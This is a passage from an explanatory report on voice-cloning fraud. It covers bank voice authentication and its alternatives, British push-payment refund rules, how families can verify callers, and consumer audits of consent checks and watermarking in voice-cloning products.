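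Some large British banks have kept biometric checks too. Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users* reports that from 20 May 2026 NatWest would change its legal basis for using voice and face data from customers' consent to its "legitimate interests". The technology would stay the same.

Suppliers have both withdrawn and announced voice authentication products. Amazon ended support for Connect Voice ID, its call-centre product, on the same day in May. But Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blamed Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, and Amazon directed its customers to another voice security company. Three months later, Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced a voice login for its own call-centre software, with optional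 one-time passwords.

A bank can also keep voice login but give it less weight. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service*, a page with text from 2014, warned that riskier transactions might still require a PIN. Under such a policy, a criminal using a cloned voice might learn an account balance but could not move the money without the PIN. The criminal could still call the customer and use the balance to pose more convincingly as the bank. Banks rarely publish how much weight they give a voice match, so outsiders can't tell how many have made this change.

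Voice login does stop ordinary impostors. HSBC UK (2020) said its system had prevented £208 million of attempted fraud between January and October of that year. But this was before a voice could be cloned from three seconds of audio, so most of the callers it stopped were probably using their own voices.

Some official statements about voice authentication still do not account for cloning. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a decision from early 2026, an ombudsman rejected a complaint from a customer who had failed a voice check at first direct, part of HSBC. She wrote that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The complaint was about regional accents and consent, and she relied on the bank's confidential account of its technology. Published tests contradict her claim about imitation. HMRC promises in its *Voice identification privacy notice* that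 its security measures will stop anyone else from using or copying a caller's voice, but no published test of voice matching supports this.

American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. That overstates the problem, because Hong and colleagues' system still rejected many clones, but it failed too often for a bank to rely on it to protect customers' savings.

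Replacing voice login with security questions would not solve the problem. About 40% of fraud involving Social Security direct deposits is linked to phone requests to change bank details, according to the Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025). The agency concluded that asking callers identifying questions was no longer enough.

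Questions can also shut out genuine customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander, "Georgia", who could not answer her bank's questions in August 2025. She lost access to online banking and said the call had made her feel like a scammer.

### Checks that do not depend on the voice

Each of the main alternatives stops some attacks and misses others:

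| Check | Against account takeover | Against push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or approval in the bank's app | Strong, unless a criminal can register a new phone | Weak, because the real customer approves |
| Call-back to a number on file | Strong, unless a criminal controls the number | Strong only if the call goes to the person the criminal is imitating |
| Payee-name check | Weak | Stops some payments to accounts in the wrong name |
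| Second approver | Useful on business accounts | Useful if the second person checks independently |
| Delay on a large or first payment | Gives the customer time to notice | Helps against urgent stories, less against long deceptions |
| Proof that the bank is calling | Helps protect login details | Stops only people posing as the bank |

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The customer's phone keeps the private key, and the bank holds the public one. At each login the bank sends a new random number, the customer unlocks the phone, and the phone signs the number with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key, and a cloned voice does not help an attacker complete any of these steps.

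The phone will also use a passkey only with the website it was created for, so a fake banking site gets nothing it can use. By contrast, NIST warns that criminals can trick people into revealing one-time codes and then pass the codes to the real site. American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* reports that Chase has begun offering passkeys for signing in and resetting passwords.

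During a phone call, the bank can send a prompt to its app on the customer's phone that states exactly what the caller has requested. The main weakness is the process for replacing a lost phone. If staff will register a new phone for anyone who sounds like the customer, a fraudster with a cloned voice can get around the app.

The same problem affects locks that prevent criminals from moving investments to another broker. A lock offers little protection from a voice clone if a phone call can remove it. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, senators reported that Fidelity and Vanguard let customers control the lock, while at J.P. Morgan, Robinhood, Webull and Wells Fargo, only customer service could turn it on or off. Robinhood and Webull have since agreed to give customers control.

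The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $77,000 per complaint. The FBI does not say how many involved cloned voices. The alert it links to these figures describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, so in many cases the criminal probably tricked the customer before approaching the bank. Passkeys also help against this kind of fraud, because the customer has no password or code to read out.

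In a call-back, the bank hangs up and calls the number it already has for the customer. This stops a criminal calling from another phone, even one that displays the customer's number. It fails if the criminal has persuaded the mobile carrier to move the customer's number to a new SIM card. The FBI recorded 971 complaints of this kind of SIM swap in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. NIST advises agencies to check for a recent SIM change before they rely on the telephone network, and to treat a change of phone number as carefully as the registration of a new device. If a bank updates the number on file after only an ordinary voice check, a criminal who passes that check could receive the call-back.

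Calling the customer does little against push payment fraud, because the customer will confirm the payment. Someone has to call the person who supposedly requested the payment. In the Fideuram case, that would have meant calling Intesa's chief executive.

Payee-name checks, such as Britain's Confirmation of Payee, compare the name the customer enters with the name on the account that will receive the money. This can expose a criminal who claims that an account belongs to the customer's daughter or regular builder. It won't help if the criminal gives the account holder's real name and a plausible reason for paying that person.

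The largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of the relevant payments, introduced the check from 2020. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, therefore suggests that much of the check's effect on fraud had already occurred by 2023.

A second approver can stop a payment when one employee has been too trusting, but adds little protection after hearing the same false story, as the Fideuram case showed. The second person should contact the supposed source of the request separately, without using any phone number or link that came with it. Chase offers private customers a weaker safeguard, letting them name a trusted contact who receives alerts about high-risk wire transfers but cannot see or use the account. The contact may be able to raise the alarm, but an alert alone doesn't hold the payment.

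Delaying payments counters the urgency that most voice scams depend on. Several firms told Frontier Economics that they now hold risky payments while specialist staff talk to the customer, which some call "breaking the spell". One firm introduced holds alongside new fraud models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming payments. It reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast. The forecast may have been too high, and nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the holds.

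Holding every large or first payment would delay many house purchases and payments for genuine emergencies. Several firms therefore consider the customer and the type of scam, as well as the amount, when choosing which payments to stop. A short delay is less useful when the victim has trusted the criminal for months. Victims of romance fraud make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance (2026).

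Customers also need a way to check that a caller is from the bank. Caller ID proves little, because criminals can fake it. A bank's app could show whether one of its staff is on the line, or the customer could hang up and call the number printed on their card. Either check would expose a caller posing as the bank's fraud department, however human the voice sounded. The app can't verify a caller who claims to be a relative, though.

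Detectors can supplement these checks, and US banks usually use them as one layer of a wider process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). A witness for the American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that seeing or hearing someone is no longer proof of identity (Benda, 2026).

### Making banks pay for push payment fraud

Stronger checks cost money and annoy customers, so a bank has less reason to introduce them if somebody else bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. Seers, in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, reports that no other country requires this.

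Suppose a customer sends £10,000 to a fraudster who uses a clone of her son's voice. Her bank must normally refund her within five days, and the bank that received the money pays half the refund, according to Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust*. Her bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse the claim if she failed to take sufficient care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, though vulnerable customers have extra protection.

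The charge on the receiving bank is the more original part of the design, since many sending banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Criminals need an account to collect the money, and only the bank that runs it can watch what arrives. Making receiving banks pay half gave all of them a financial reason to find and close criminals' accounts.

Frontier Economics found that firms changed their behaviour most where the rules had added the most liability. Firms outside the voluntary code more often described major new investment. One said the rules had led its chief executive to review all its fraud controls. Firms that had followed the code mostly said the new rules had sped up existing plans, except on incoming payments, where their liability had also increased.

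The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities, but only for payments within Britain. They exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below the cap. A large company deceived by a clone of its finance director's voice has no claim under these rules, so it has to rely on its own payment controls.

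Because of these exclusions, published refund rates vary widely:

| Share refunded | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 61% | All push payment losses in 2025, including business and international payments |
| 65% | Losses through Britain's main instant payment system after the rules began, including some outside their scope |
| 88% | Money lost in cases within the rules, October 2024 to March 2026 |
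| 97% | Claims within the rules, in the regulator's summary of Frontier's review |

The 61% figure comes from City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, and the 88% figure, or £316 million, comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The 65% rate was up from 54% before the rules. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded their data differently.

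The regulator has found no sign that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as some critics feared they would. But only 24% of consumers in one survey knew about the policy, so the effect could still appear as awareness grows.

### Did push payment fraud rise or fall?

UK losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, the highest since 2021, according to UK Finance. Cases rose by 7% to 248,070, PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* reports. Three weeks after these figures appeared, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reported an annual fall, citing Frontier's review.

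Both can be true, because UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Suppose a man pays into a fake investment scheme in March 2024, discovers the fraud in February 2025 and gets a decision from his bank in April. UK Finance adds the loss to its 2025 total, even though he paid before the refund rules began.

Frontier would leave this case out because, to compare periods fairly, it counted only losses from frauds that victims reported within six months. By that measure, monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than between April and December 2023. The method captured 80% of the reported losses from the earlier period, but it is least reliable for slow frauds. UK Finance objects that the method undercounts investment and romance scams, which are rising sharply according to its own figures. Investment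 scams cost a record £221.5 million in 2025.

UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments, which the refund rules don't cover. International losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, perhaps partly because criminals moved to payments that banks did not have to refund. Frontier says its data agree with UK Finance's once it counts claims in the same way and leaves out investment scams.

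The fall in quickly discovered fraud therefore looks real, but it is harder to say how much of it the rules caused. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier points out that losses fell most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, where the rules gave the strongest incentive to improve. But a firm that has an unusually bad year often does better the next year anyway. Frontier concludes that the rules caused at least part of the fall, while the regulator attributed the whole £73 million to the policy.

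The estimated benefit is also modest compared with its cost. Frontier puts the additional cost of prevention, claims handling and compliance at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. That estimate could be too low if fraud would otherwise have grown, or too high if criminals moved elsewhere.

None of these figures counts voice cloning separately, so they can't show whether clones contributed to the 19% rise or whether the rules reduced the use of clones. Banks and the regulator agree that technology and telecoms companies should do more, since most of these frauds begin on their services. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026.

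### Getting the money back

A refund compensates the victim, but the criminal keeps the money unless a bank freezes it in time. In the United States, an FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds and tries to trace the money if it has moved to a second account. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

That rate applies only to the cases the team took on. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses victims reported to the FBI that year. The team needs a prompt report and a bank account to trace, which many victims can't provide. Freezing money is only the first step towards returning it. Among victims aged 60 and over, banks froze about half of the $65 million involved.

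British firms recovered less. In the first year of the refund rules, sending banks got back 16% of the money in reimbursable claims and recovered at least some money in 28% of cases. The two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because the British figure covers ordinary claims and counts money that banks actually recovered.

Speed matters most when criminals split up the money, and it is better to stop the transfers before they leave the bank. The FBI reports that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once, so a bank that waits for the customer to complain may have to trace the money to dozens of accounts.

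Banks can sometimes catch a fraud because the receiving account was used in an earlier one. In March 2025 the FBI had an account frozen after a defrauded house buyer sent $1.3 million to it. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be fake. The city's bank then recalled the wire.

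## How families can verify a caller

A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the phone can hang up and call him on his own number, or ask the caller for a code word the family agreed on beforehand. Neither check requires her to judge the voice. ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) advises people to ask whether the story is true.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends both checks. It also recommends listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice to tell a relative from a clone, but listening experiments provide little support for that advice.

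### Hanging up and calling back

To call back, the grandmother hangs up and dials the number she has long had for her grandson. If he answers and says he is at work, the story was false. If he confirms the story, she knows the speaker has his phone, which is much better evidence than a familiar voice.

The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* warns that criminals can fake a relative's number on an incoming call. Faking the number doesn't normally let them receive calls made to it, so a family member who calls that number should still reach the relative's real phone.

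Family members who call back to check a caller's identity have to use the number they had already saved. *'Coffee with mayo and onions'*, a press release from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, gives a common opening: "Hi mum, it's me, I've got a new number." If the mother replaces the old number with the new one, she will reach the criminal when she later calls back. Police in Hokkaido, Japan, tell people to try the number they already had, even if the caller says it has changed.

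People who phone a relative to check a suspicious story often get no answer. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an American retirement community. Many already made such calls, but some pointed out that this fails when the relative can't be reached. An unanswered call is not evidence for the story, since people often miss calls. The next step is to text the relative and ring whoever is likely to be with them.

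Families can check a caller's claim by contacting the relative who is supposedly in danger. *The secret codewords that scammers hate* (Germain, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Benz, a mother in Buffalo, New York, escaped a scam this way in September 2025. She heard what sounded like her 16-year-old son sobbing, and then a man threatened to kill him unless she brought $7,500 to a car park. Her other son got hold of the boy, who was at a football game.

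Some callers forbid the victim to hang up. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that Deborah Del Mastro followed her caller's instructions for five hours, and that he asked whether anyone was with her. WSLS's *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams on the rise* suggests texting the relative or calling from another phone. Someone else in the room can do this while the victim keeps talking.

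### Asking for a code word

Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends a simple, random phrase that is easy to remember and different from any password. Family members should share it in person, change it occasionally, and replace it at once if it may have leaked. During a suspicious call, the parent asks for the phrase and gives no hint.

A caller who gives the correct phrase is probably genuine if the family has kept it private, because public recordings of a voice won't reveal it. Sending money may still be unwise, because the real son could be passing on a story that a fraudster has told him.

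A caller who gets the phrase wrong may still be a real relative. A teenager who has just crashed a car, for example, may well forget a phrase the family chose two years ago. ABN AMRO therefore overstates the case when it tells customers that a caller who doesn't know the phrase is a scammer. Its advice that they can end the call is still right, provided they then call the relative's own number.

Families can also give the phrase away if a friend overhears it or a frightened parent blurts it out to help the caller remember. The check also requires a conversation, but in both the Del Mastro and Benz calls, the familiar voice said very little before a stranger took over. A parent can insist that the child say the phrase, but a man making threats can refuse.

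*Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) describes one blogger's proposal for a family code that changes every 30 seconds. Everyone in the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, the kind people use to sign in to websites. Each phone combines the key from the QR code with the current time to produce the same six digits. On a call, each person reads out half of them, so a criminal guessing three digits would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. An overheard code soon expires, and nobody has to remember it. However, a relative who really has lost their phone will have no code to read.

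### Code words and private questions

Families with no code word can ask a question instead. One woman in the focus groups had recently received a call from a supposed grandson and asked his name. He said she ought to know it. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. She also avoided the common mistake of guessing a name, which the caller can then adopt.

The Surrey commissioner suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory. This needs no preparation, and the question can be different each time. But the parent has to think of one in a panic, and posts and stolen data can reveal details that families think of as private, such as a pet's name, a school or last summer's holiday. It is better to ask about something too trivial to post, such as what broke in the kitchen at the last visit, though a genuine caller may not remember it.

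| Check | What a correct response shows | Can a real relative pass on a borrowed phone? | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to the saved number | The speaker has the relative's phone | No | Nobody answers |
| Fixed code word | The caller knows the phrase | Yes | Someone forgets it or gives it away |
| Rotating code | The caller can see the family's current code | Only with their own app to hand | Someone has no app |
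| Private question | The caller knows the answer | Yes | The answer is online, or the relative forgets |

A code word is the better choice for families who will set one up and remember it. But families should first call the person back on a number they already have whenever possible, because this can expose the fraud even if the criminal has learned every family secret.

### A call asking for $5,000

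Suppose Ruth's phone rings and shows her daughter Nina's name. The caller is crying and sounds like Nina. She says she has hit a cyclist and that a lawyer needs $5,000 within the hour to keep her out of jail.

Ruth asks for the family phrase. The caller sobs that she can't think. A man comes on and says he is the lawyer. Ruth is now more suspicious, but a real daughter might also forget the phrase after a crash. She asks which police station is holding Nina, says she will call back, and hangs up at 2:08.

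Ruth calls Nina's saved number and gets voicemail. She sends a text and calls Nina's husband, who last heard from her at lunchtime. The "lawyer" calls twice more, but Ruth doesn't answer. She finds the police station's number on its official website, and the officer who answers has no record of Nina. Then she calls Nina's office, where a colleague fetches Nina from a meeting. Nina comes to the phone at 2:21.

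Ruth placed that last call herself, to a number she found independently. If Nina's name had appeared on her screen again, she would have had to hang up and dial. If the police had confirmed the arrest, Ruth could have asked them what Nina needed and whom to pay. If she had reached nobody by 3:05, she should still have kept the money, because a real lawyer can wait for payment and a wire transfer is hard to recover.

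A kidnapping threat is harder to handle because refusing to pay might seem to put the child in danger. In that case, Ruth should get someone to call the police on another phone while the search for Nina continues.

### What researchers have tested

No published trial appears to have tested whether a code word or a call-back rule reduces a family's losses. The FBI, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau and several banks recommend code words because the logic is sound, but nobody knows how many frightened parents would remember to ask for one.

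The nearest evidence comes from fraud education, and it is mixed. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of short online lessons about investment fraud with 2,000 American adults. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, says that the benefit lasted three months only among people who received a reminder, and that it had gone by six months. According to the FINRA Foundation, the benefit was also concentrated among people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy.

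In a small study described in the same review, people who received a leaflet about technical support scams did no better against a staged scam two weeks later than people who had received nothing. Practice may work better than information. In a 2003 study by AARP, an American organisation for older people, participants who had made their own plan for getting off a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later test call. A family that rehearses hanging up and dialling is doing something similar.

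*A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) measured real victimisation and found that warnings sent by post reduced repeat fraud among older people who had already fallen for mail fraud. But these people had time to think about a letter, and a distress call is designed to prevent that.

Japanese police surveys suggest why warnings about phone fraud can fail. Japan has long had a fraud known as "it's me", in which the caller poses as a son or grandson. Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) found that 92.5% of victims had known about it beforehand. In Yamanashi Prefectural Police's *アンケート結果* (2024), a survey of 65 phone fraud victims, 80% had known such fraud well, yet 77% never considered it during the call. Neither survey included people who had resisted, so knowledge may still help. But a check that depends on suspicion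 will often not happen. Families would do better to call back after every unexpected, urgent request for money, even when they feel sure of the voice.

Few families have agreed on a code word. In a New Zealand survey, 7% of people had one, according to Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour*. Among more than 1,000 Dutch people who help someone else with online banking, ABN AMRO found that one in six had one, though this group probably thinks about fraud more than most. Half of the helpers said they planned to agree on one. If 7% of targeted families had a code word and half of those remembered to ask for it, families would ask for it in three or four of every 100 scam calls.

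In a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank, 8% said they would send whatever money a friend or relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange (CNN, 2024).

### When someone else steps in

A second person may notice a scam that the victim can't see. *How to recognize and block AI-powered scam attempts* (Solman, 2026) describes Jane Dean, 72, who had sent $26,000 to a caller posing as a government official and was about to send another $30,000. Her bank manager looked up the delivery address and showed her an empty house on a building site. Dean said she had always watched for red flags, but on the phone "my red flags did not work".

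Nara Prefectural Police's *特殊詐欺のアンケート結果令和４年中* (2023), another Japanese survey, found that 93.3% of 149 victims had consulted nobody before they lost money. Among 1,472 people who avoided a loss, 44% had consulted someone. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking, because everyone in the second group had contacted the police in time. Still, the results are consistent with the cases in which a brother or a bank manager stopped the fraud.

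Interruptions can fail too. The FTC's advisory group cites interviews with people who bought gift cards for scammers. They had seen the shop's warning signs, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs. Scammers find it harder to prepare for a person who asks questions and checks the answers, as Dean's manager did, than for a printed sign.

### Dementia and relatives who are hard to reach

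Declining cognition predicts fraud victimisation, according to *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*. Code words work poorly for people with dementia, who have to remember both the phrase and why they should ask for it. Hokkaido Police offer a card to stick on the telephone, with spaces for relatives' numbers and a code word. The card also lists stories that fraudsters typically tell, including one about a son with a polyp in his throat. The polyp presumably explained why the caller didn't sound like the son, an excuse that a fraudster with a good voice clone doesn't need.

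On a card kept beside the phone, phone numbers are safer than a code word. Visitors can read the code word, and a confused person may read it aloud to anyone who asks. The instruction "Hang up and call Peter", with Peter's number in large print, reveals little.

As a person's memory gets worse, relatives may have to rely on measures that don't depend on that person. The FTC's group suggests call blocking and, particularly after repeated fraud, limits on how much money an account can release. Both take away some independence, and blocking can also stop important calls. Some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants had missed urgent medical messages because they ignored unknown callers. Families have little evidence to help them choose among these measures, and the FTC's group calls for studies that include people with cognitive impairment.

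A code word is most useful when a family cannot rely on calling the person back, for example because a daughter works at sea or a son often borrows phones. These families also need a second contact, such as an employer or flatmate, and a rule that nobody sends money until that contact has confirmed the story.

Blind people have fewer ways to check a caller's identity other than by voice. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for people with little or no sight, said that her family had agreed on code words, without any official guidance, after older people they knew received fake emergency calls. A video call would not have helped her, and the Arup fraud showed that video calls can also deceive sighted people.

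### Keeping a voice off the internet

The FBI also advises people to limit recordings of their voice online where possible, make their social media accounts private and accept only followers they know. This could deter a criminal who is looking for an easy target. But a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, so removing most videos may not help. Friends, schools and employers post recordings too, and deleting a recording does not remove copies that others have downloaded.

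Keeping your voice offline is impractical for some people. A security specialist cloned the voice of Solman, a television reporter, from online recordings in ten minutes, using free tools. Solman can't do his job without publishing his voice, and neither can many teachers, musicians or local politicians. Teenagers who stop posting videos lose part of their social life to avoid a scam that may never be attempted.

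Private accounts also hide the names of relatives, travel plans and daily routines that make a false story believable. That may matter more than hiding the voice, because a sobbing stranger can sometimes pass for a daughter without any recording of her. Nobody appears to have measured whether people with fewer public recordings receive fewer of these calls. Changing the privacy settings takes a few minutes and is worth doing for someone who rarely posts, but someone whose voice is already public would use the time better by giving their parents a second number to call.

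## Tests of watermarks and safeguards in voice-cloning products

People whose voices are already online can't stop criminals from copying them, but companies that sell cloning software can refuse to make the copy or mark the output so that others can recognise it. Consumer testers have found that several well-known products did very little to block such copies. Watermarks can identify speech from a particular generator with few false alarms, but transmission over a phone call can damage them, and criminals can use generators that don't add them.

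### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

The testers took publicly available audio of a colleague and tried to clone the voice with each product. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, says they succeeded easily with the four products that asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI and Descript required the user to speak a set phrase first. The prices and the verdicts on those two products come from NBC Miami:

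| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | How the check held up | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | No obstacle | $5 |
| Lovo | Ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| Speechify | Ticked box | No obstacle | Free |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded live | Easily bypassed | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective | Free |

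Some reports of the audit say that four products failed and others say five, depending on whether they count Resemble AI's product. The company told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

Descript had the best consent check, but like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, it opened an account for anyone who gave a name or an email address. It might therefore have struggled to identify someone who got past the check. ElevenLabs charged for a clone, which normally leaves a payment record, but it did not check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

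Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so its "four out of six" result is not an estimate for the whole market. A test with one colleague's voice also can't establish a success rate for Descript's check. But a consent checkbox works the same way for every voice, so one trial is enough to show that it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie.

In 2024, the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms and found that most made "little or no attempt" to confirm consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) reported that six popular tools produced election disinformation in 80% of its tests.

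### What a proper consent check involves

Consumer Reports recommends that companies ask for a recording of a unique script. A thorough version of this check works as follows:

1. The site shows the user a new, random sentence and allows a short time to read it aloud.
2. Speech recognition confirms that the recording contains those words.
3. Speaker verification compares the recording with the sample to be cloned.
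4. A detector judges whether the recording is itself synthetic.

An old interview will not contain the random sentence, and a stranger who reads the sentence aloud should fail the voice comparison. The detector is the least reliable part, for the same reasons that detectors are unreliable elsewhere. NBC reported that Descript's statement was difficult to fake except with a clone from another service. That gap matters less than it seems because a criminal who can already clone the voice elsewhere has little need for Descript.

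A strict check also turns away some people with a good reason to clone a voice. For example, a woman who has lost her speech may have hours of old recordings but be unable to read a new sentence aloud. Company staff could handle such requests by hand. Consumer Reports suggests that firms consider supervising all voice cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product.

### After the audit

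ElevenLabs listed its safety measures in reply to the audit, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. They included customer screening, signed metadata, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and a "voice CAPTCHA", which is a spoken test that the user has to pass. But Consumer Reports had made its clone by ticking a box, so the spoken test evidently did not apply to the feature its testers used.

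More than 75,000 people then signed a petition asking the FTC to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many users had tried to clone a blocked voice, how many of them the company had stopped in time, and how many had succeeded. Outsiders have never had these numbers. She also asked whether the public and the police can check a clip for a watermark.

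ElevenLabs said it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including a block on cloning public figures and both automated and human review, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The published statement contains no figures, so it doesn't show how well these measures work. The other three did not immediately respond to Axios, which noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

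### The complaint about Speechify

On 27 July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and law students at UCLA asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify for unfair and deceptive practices. Their evidence comes from accounts they opened on the company's free and paid services.

By then Speechify was showing users a script to read before it cloned a voice, a step that resembled the safeguard Consumer Reports had recommended. But according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the site never checked whether the recording matched the script, and it accepted one that did not. The user then only had to tick a box and enter a name, which could be false.

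The testers cloned the voices of one private person and former president Joe Biden. They had the Biden clone repeat the message of a January 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. They also submitted texts modelled on known frauds, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. The site turned all of them into speech without a warning. The complaint omits how many texts the testers tried, but the examples are so blatant that even a basic filter should have stopped some of them.

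The complaint is less convincing about whether users can be traced. It says that Speechify asks only for an email address at sign-up, so criminals leave no trail to a real person. But it also says that voice cloning starts with a plan advertised at $19 a month and billed for a full year, or about $228. Most people who pay that leave card details, even if some use stolen cards. The complaint adds that users can get around the limits on using cloned voices without a subscription.

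Its legal argument is that the script prompt is deceptive because it gives users the false impression that Speechify verifies consent, and that the lack of real checks is unfair because people whose voices are cloned suffer harm they can't avoid. The unfairness argument fits fraud better, since a fraud victim has probably never seen Speechify's website and so wouldn't have been misled by it.

Speechify could argue that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post, covers audio its users create. The Federation argues that the law does not apply because Speechify's own model produces the speech, while the user supplies only text and a short voice sample.

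These are allegations by an advocacy group, and no regulator or court has endorsed them in the published documents. A news search found no reply from Speechify. According to the complaint, the company also did not answer Consumer Reports' questions in 2025.

### Lists, filters and records

A voice-cloning product can block the cloning of public figures' voices with the same technology as a voice login. The company stores an embedding of each protected voice, compares every new sample with all of them, and refuses to clone a close match. A longer list will turn away more legitimate customers. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a list of 500 voices would block about 5% of them.

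The list of blocked voices would have stopped the Biden clone and might stop an impostor from copying a defence minister's voice. It doesn't protect people who aren't famous, such as Deborah Del Mastro's daughter.

Consumer Reports also wants companies to block phrases that scammers commonly use. This could catch a false tax demand or a request for gift card codes. But the voice that Del Mastro heard said only that it was sorry and scared, which a scriptwriter could also want in a radio play. Live voice conversion has no written text to check, so the company would have to transcribe the speech as it arrived.

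Identity checks and records are more useful after a fraud. If a company keeps a log of who generated each clip and when, the police can ask it to search for a suspicious recording. Consumer Reports recommends collecting card details for this reason. The log may deter some criminals, but the company has to store what all its honest customers say. The police also need a recording of the call, which victims of distress scams rarely have.

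The police have to know which company to ask before they can search for a clip. Within days of the New Hampshire robocall, the security company Pindrop announced that it had identified the text-to-speech system used, and Brookman testified that the clone was made with ElevenLabs. A company can also train a classifier to recognise only its own output, which is easier than general detection because the synthesiser is always familiar.

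A bank would need many such classifiers, though, and their false alarms would add up. If it used classifiers from 20 companies, and each wrongly flagged a different 1% of genuine calls, the bank would flag 20% of them.

### How a watermark works

Signed metadata is a digital label, attached to an audio file, that records where the file came from. A phone call transmits only the sound, so the label is lost. A watermark is part of the sound itself. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), by San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, describes AudioSeal, a well-known watermark.

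AudioSeal consists of two neural networks that its developers trained together. The first takes a speech clip and produces a faint signal of the same length, which the software adds to the clip. The second learns to tell marked clips from unmarked ones. The developers distorted the clips in various ways during training so that the first network would learn to produce a signal that survives such changes.

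They also penalise the network for any change that people would hear. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in time and pitch, so the network can put more of its signal where the voice is loud. A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to hear.

The detector scores every sample of audio, at 16,000 samples per second, so it can show which part of a recording is watermarked, for example when someone has inserted a synthetic sentence into a real interview. To judge a whole clip, the operator combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold.

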